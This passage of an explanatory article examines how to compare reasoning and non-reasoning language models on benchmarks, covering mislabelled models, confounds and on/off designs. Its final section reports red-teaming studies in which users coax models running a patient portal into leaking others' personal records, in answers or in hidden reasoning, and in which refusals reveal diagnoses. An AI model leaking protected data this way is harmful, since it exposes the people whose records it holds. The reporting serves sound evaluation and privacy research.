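In the same example, the observed gap depends on how good the misfiled reasoning models are:

| Average of the misfiled reasoning models | Average of the other group | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 30 points |
| 55 | 45 | 25 points |
| 70 (typical) | 50 | 20 points |
| 85 | 55 | 15 points |

Misclassified models are often unusual, because ambiguous cases tend to be hybrids, small models or recent releases. In Akimitsu's economics test, for instance, models with an unused reasoning mode scored between the clear reasoning models and the clear non-reasoning models.

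### One wrong label among 25 models

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models with people on sentences such as "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50\$". Most people take this to mean that there will be no money if the lawn isn't mowed, although strict logic leaves that open. In "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", the pizza is there whether or not you're hungry. In the critical questions, the researchers made the "if" part false and asked about the rest.

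The researchers found no effect of model type on accuracy, which averaged 63.8% for "generative" models, 65.3% for hybrids and 64.8% for reasoning models. But they classed GPT-4o-mini as a reasoning model and GPT-4o as a generative one, though neither has a reasoning mode.

When the six hybrids are left out, GPT-4o-mini is one of nine models in the reasoning group, so $a = 1/9$ and $b = 0$. If it were typical, mislabeling it would shrink the gap by only a ninth, and the corrected difference would be about 1.1 points instead of 1.0, so the error would seem harmless.

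Morosi and colleagues describe two main patterns of response. Some models followed strict logic and did badly on the critical questions. Others treated every "if" as "only if", which gave good results on sentences like the one about the lawn. GPT-4o-mini was the only one of the nine models labelled as reasoning models that did this. Once it is moved to the generative group, none of the eight remaining reasoning models follows that pattern, compared with six of the eleven generative models. The sample is small, and the researchers note that their groups were unbalanced, but average accuracy and one wrong label had hidden a fairly clear difference in behaviour.

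The study also classifies Claude Opus 4 as a reasoning model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a hybrid, although both can run with thinking on or off. If Opus 4 ran without thinking, the share of errors in the reasoning group rises to two in nine.

### Differences that travel with the label

Even with perfect labels, comparing reasoning models with others is difficult because they also differ in size, age, base model and test settings. The results of Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, give a sense of how much these differences can matter. They tested models on two sets of questions from Korean qualification exams, one for technical trades and one for professions such as law and medicine. Of the 32 entries in their main results, 13 are for reasoning models or modes.

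The reasoning entries average 70.2% and the others 59.3%, a gap of 10.8 points. Six models appear twice, with thinking on and off:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 55.0% | 62.8% | 7.8 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.2% | 62.8% | 7.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.8% | 64.8% | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 65.7% | 71.2% | 5.6 points |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 62.3% | 70.1% | 7.8 points |
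| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 78.5% | 2.8 points |

The average gain is 5.7 points, so nearly half of the gap between the groups probably comes from which models are in them. The non-reasoning group includes older and weaker models, such as Aya Expanse 32B at 32.1%, that have no counterpart in the other group.

**Size.** OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, but it markets the "mini" versions as smaller. On the Korean exams, o3-mini scored 9.5 points lower than GPT-4.1, and o1 scored 5.2 points higher. Reasoning therefore seems to hurt or help depending on which reasoning model an evaluator compares with GPT-4.1.

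When models are compared by release date, newer ones are usually better, but default settings also change between generations. In the thesis on computer-checked proofs, Yao compared new models with older models' results on the same 423 problems. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, up from 22.5% for GPT-5, but GPT-5.4-mini solved none, down from 2.6% for GPT-5-mini. Yao concludes that cheaper models have improved very little when reasoning is off.

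That conclusion is doubtful, because the older models may have been reasoning. According to Yao, the original test's code sent no reasoning setting. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini reason by default, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini do not. The test therefore probably compared older models that were reasoning with newer ones that weren't, which would make GPT-5.4's small lead more impressive than it looks.

*FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) compares reasoning models with their "non-thinking counterparts". The term covers both the same model with thinking turned off and a separate chat model from the same base, and the team usually does not distinguish between them. When the counterpart is a separate model, the developer may have changed much more than the reasoning. A developer can also withdraw a counterpart. During the study, DeepSeek replaced V3 and R1 with V3.1 on the same API, so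 the team had to use other hosts for the older models.

A shared token limit works against models that write more. In the FlagEval tests, the thinking version of Qwen3-Next used around 30,000 tokens per problem on average, nearly twice what Artificial Analysis allows a non-reasoning model. Yao tried to run every model with a limit of 16,384 tokens and found that GPT-5.5 often used them all on reasoning and returned no answer. Separate limits for reasoning and non-reasoning models avoid this, but they give one group more tokens than the other, including for working written out in the answer.

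Hong and colleagues always took the most probable next token for non-reasoning models but used a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models. Qwen3-32B appears in their results both with and without thinking, so its two scores also differ in sampling method. Some reasoning models did worse with Korean prompts, so the researchers tested those models in both Korean and English and reported the better average, which gave those models two chances. They prompted non-reasoning models to think step by step, so the gains in the table measure the benefit of a reasoning mode over prompted step-by-step reasoning, not over direct answers.

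### Turning one model's reasoning on and off

Running the same checkpoint with its reasoning mode on and off holds size, age and base model constant. This is the best available way to estimate what the mode adds to a given model, as long as the evaluator also uses the same sampling settings for both runs and reports how much step-by-step working the model writes with the mode off.

The estimated effect of thinking can depend on the measure. Most of the professional exams require at least 40% in every subject and 60% overall to pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 10 of the 14 exams with thinking off and 12 with it on. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose 7.8 points with thinking on, but it passed two exams instead of three.

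The design also covers only models that let users switch reasoning on or off. The same results include GPT-4.1 and the o-series, but OpenAI has not said which of them share a base model, so comparing any two of them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek says that R1 and V3 share a base model. R1 scored 11.7 points more than V3, twice the average gain from switching reasoning on, but that difference includes the effects of everything DeepSeek changed in post-training.

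### Pairs of checkpoints from one base

When there is no switch, evaluators can compare two checkpoints that a developer trained from the same base. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026) uses two pairs. Ai2's OLMo 3.1 32B Think and Instruct do share a base. The paper describes the other pair as an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct model "post-trained from the same base models".

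Models of 80 and 30 billion parameters cannot come from one base, because post-training does not change the number of weights. The paper calls the thinking model "30b" elsewhere and gives it the same version number as the instruct model, so "80b" is probably a slip. If the researchers did run an 80-billion-parameter model, the pair is not matched, and only the OLMo pair supports their claims about models with a common base.

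Each of the 200 test problems involves judging whether a conclusion follows, and in many of them everyday judgment and formal logic give different answers. One example starts from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5, and concludes that if the sum is 5, a blue car is outside. This is valid in classical logic because an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true, but hardly anyone would accept it in conversation. The researchers counted the everyday answer as correct, and reasoning models scored close to 0% on problems of this type. Where the two answers differed, instruct models prompted to think step by step often did better than their thinking versions.

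The result depends on the answer key. For problems where the two standards disagree, the paper defines formalist bias as

$$\mathrm{FB} = \mathrm{FA} - \mathrm{EA}$$

where FA is the share of answers that match formal logic and EA the share that match everyday judgment. A model that always follows logic has a bias of 1, and one that always follows everyday judgment has −1. Scored by formal logic, the same answers would put the reasoning models ahead.

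The researchers also told the models which standard to use. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, both instruct models did about as well as the reasoning models. The models in each pair therefore seem to differ mainly in which standard they use by default, and less in whether they can apply formal logic.

Even the OLMo pair differs in more than its reasoning. In some conditions, the instruct model answered "undetermined" to as many as 95% of the problems, which counts as a failure to match the everyday answer. The instruct models also ran at temperature 0, while the thinking models ran at their default settings. Comparing a pair like this can show the overall effect of a developer's reasoning training on a base model, but can't separate the effect of written reasoning from the effects of other training data or of behaviors such as declining to give a definite answer.

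### Reasoning off for everyone

Another approach is to turn reasoning off in every model, as Yao did for the first set of results in the thesis. Yao gave each model five attempts at every problem. Later runs used medium effort, but they also let the models build on earlier attempts, search a library of mathematics and make ten calls per problem.

| Model | Solved, reasoning off | Solved, medium effort with tools |
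|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 36.6% |

GPT-5.4's gain of 35.7 points cannot be attributed to reasoning, because several other things changed at the same time. The ranking of the models also changed, with GPT-5.4-mini moving from last place to second. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini wrote no visible working, while more than half of Sonnet's output was working in the answer section, so turning reasoning off did not make for an equal comparison between the two.

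Yao says that Gemini 3 Flash does not reason at its default setting, but Akimitsu classes it among the models that do. If Akimitsu is right, one of the models in the "off" comparison was reasoning.

Turning reasoning off also limits which models an evaluator can include. Yao left out Gemini 3 Pro because it always reasons, and an evaluator would have to exclude the strongest current models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same grounds. The results show how models perform in a mode that many customers never use.

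Each of these designs answers a different question:

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled models against all others | how two sets of products perform | how much of the gap comes from reasoning |
| One checkpoint, mode on and off | what the mode adds to that model | whether other models gain as much, and how much working remains with the mode off |
| Two checkpoints from one base | what a developer's reasoning recipe adds | which part of the recipe matters |
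| Every model with reasoning off | how models compare without a reasoning section | what reasoning would add, and how always-on models compare |
| One checkpoint at several effort levels | what more reasoning adds | what the first stretch of reasoning adds |

The last row is the design behind ARC Prize's connected points.

### Safety scores and the reasoning section

Evaluators usually judge capability by the final answer alone. For safety, they also have to choose whether to check the reasoning section, because a model can write something harmful or private there and leave it out of the answer. The *FlagEval Findings Report* calculates accuracy from the answer, but for harmful requests it checks the answer and the reasoning separately for usable details.

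*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) showed that the choice of criterion can reverse a result. The tests put a model in charge of a service such as a hospital's patient portal. The model's instructions contained three invented personal records and a rule to give each user only their own data. A logged-in user then tried to get someone else's data, for example by quoting a wrong social security number and asking the model to correct it.

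Otroshi Shahreza counts an answer leak when protected data appears in the answer, and a hidden leak when it appears only in the reasoning. Exposure is a leak in either place. If $A$ and $H$ are the shares of replies with an answer leak and a hidden leak, then

$$E = A + H$$

With thinking off there is no reasoning section, so exposure and answer leaks are the same.

| Model | Leaks, thinking off | Answer leaks, thinking on | Exposure, thinking on |
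|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 42% | 65% |
| Apertus 8B | 69% | 79% | 87% |

Thinking lowers Qwen3 8B's leak rate by 13 points when only the answer is counted, but raises it by 10 points when the reasoning is counted too, because another 23% of replies leak only in the reasoning. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, leaks more with thinking by either measure. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, but it exposed them in 50% of replies when the reasoning was included.

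The comparison is well controlled for Qwen3 and Apertus because each model used the same weights in both modes and every run used temperature 0. However, the rates with thinking on exclude replies whose reasoning did not finish within the token limit.

Part of Qwen's apparent improvement may come from whether text appears in the reasoning or the answer. In an example from the study, Apertus 8B with thinking off wrote that it could not confirm or correct a number, then gave the correct one in the next sentence. With thinking on, it wrote the number in its reasoning, followed by a conclusion that it had to refuse, and its answer was a refusal. Similar text counts as an answer leak with thinking off and a hidden leak with thinking on. Models that write their working into the answer therefore look worse on an answer-only test than models with a separate section for it.

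Whether a hidden leak does any harm depends on who can read the reasoning. Otroshi Shahreza counts hidden leaks because some products display the reasoning, it may remain in logs, and some services return it to the model in the next turn. When the researcher continued conversations that had a hidden leak, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 second turns. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

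Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar split in *Leaky Thoughts*. They gave models invented user profiles and asked whether to share particular details in situations such as booking a restaurant. They made three reasoning models think for longer by replacing the tag that ends their reasoning with phrases like "But, wait". Raising the reasoning budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens made answers more private by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning sections with private data rose by 12.35 points. The models became more reluctant to share anything, including details they should have shared.

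Green and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same family. All four reasoning models built on Qwen 2.5 32B scored worse on privacy than the ordinary version, one of them by 27 points. An evaluator who tested only effort levels would have missed this difference and seen only that more reasoning made answers safer.

Outsiders can measure exposure only for models that show their full reasoning, which excludes most commercial ones. If a study judges the reasoning wherever it is available, it will judge more text from open-weight models, giving them more chances to fail. Reporting answer leaks and exposure separately at least keeps the answer scores comparable.

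Reading both sections still doesn't catch every leak, because a refusal can reveal information. Otroshi Shahreza asked whether another person in the records had a mental health diagnosis. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of people who had one and 25% of people who didn't, and it mostly answered "no" for the rest of those who didn't. The model had looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding to refuse. A test that counts refusals as safe would pass most of these replies, although a user could learn a good deal from them about who has a diagnosis.
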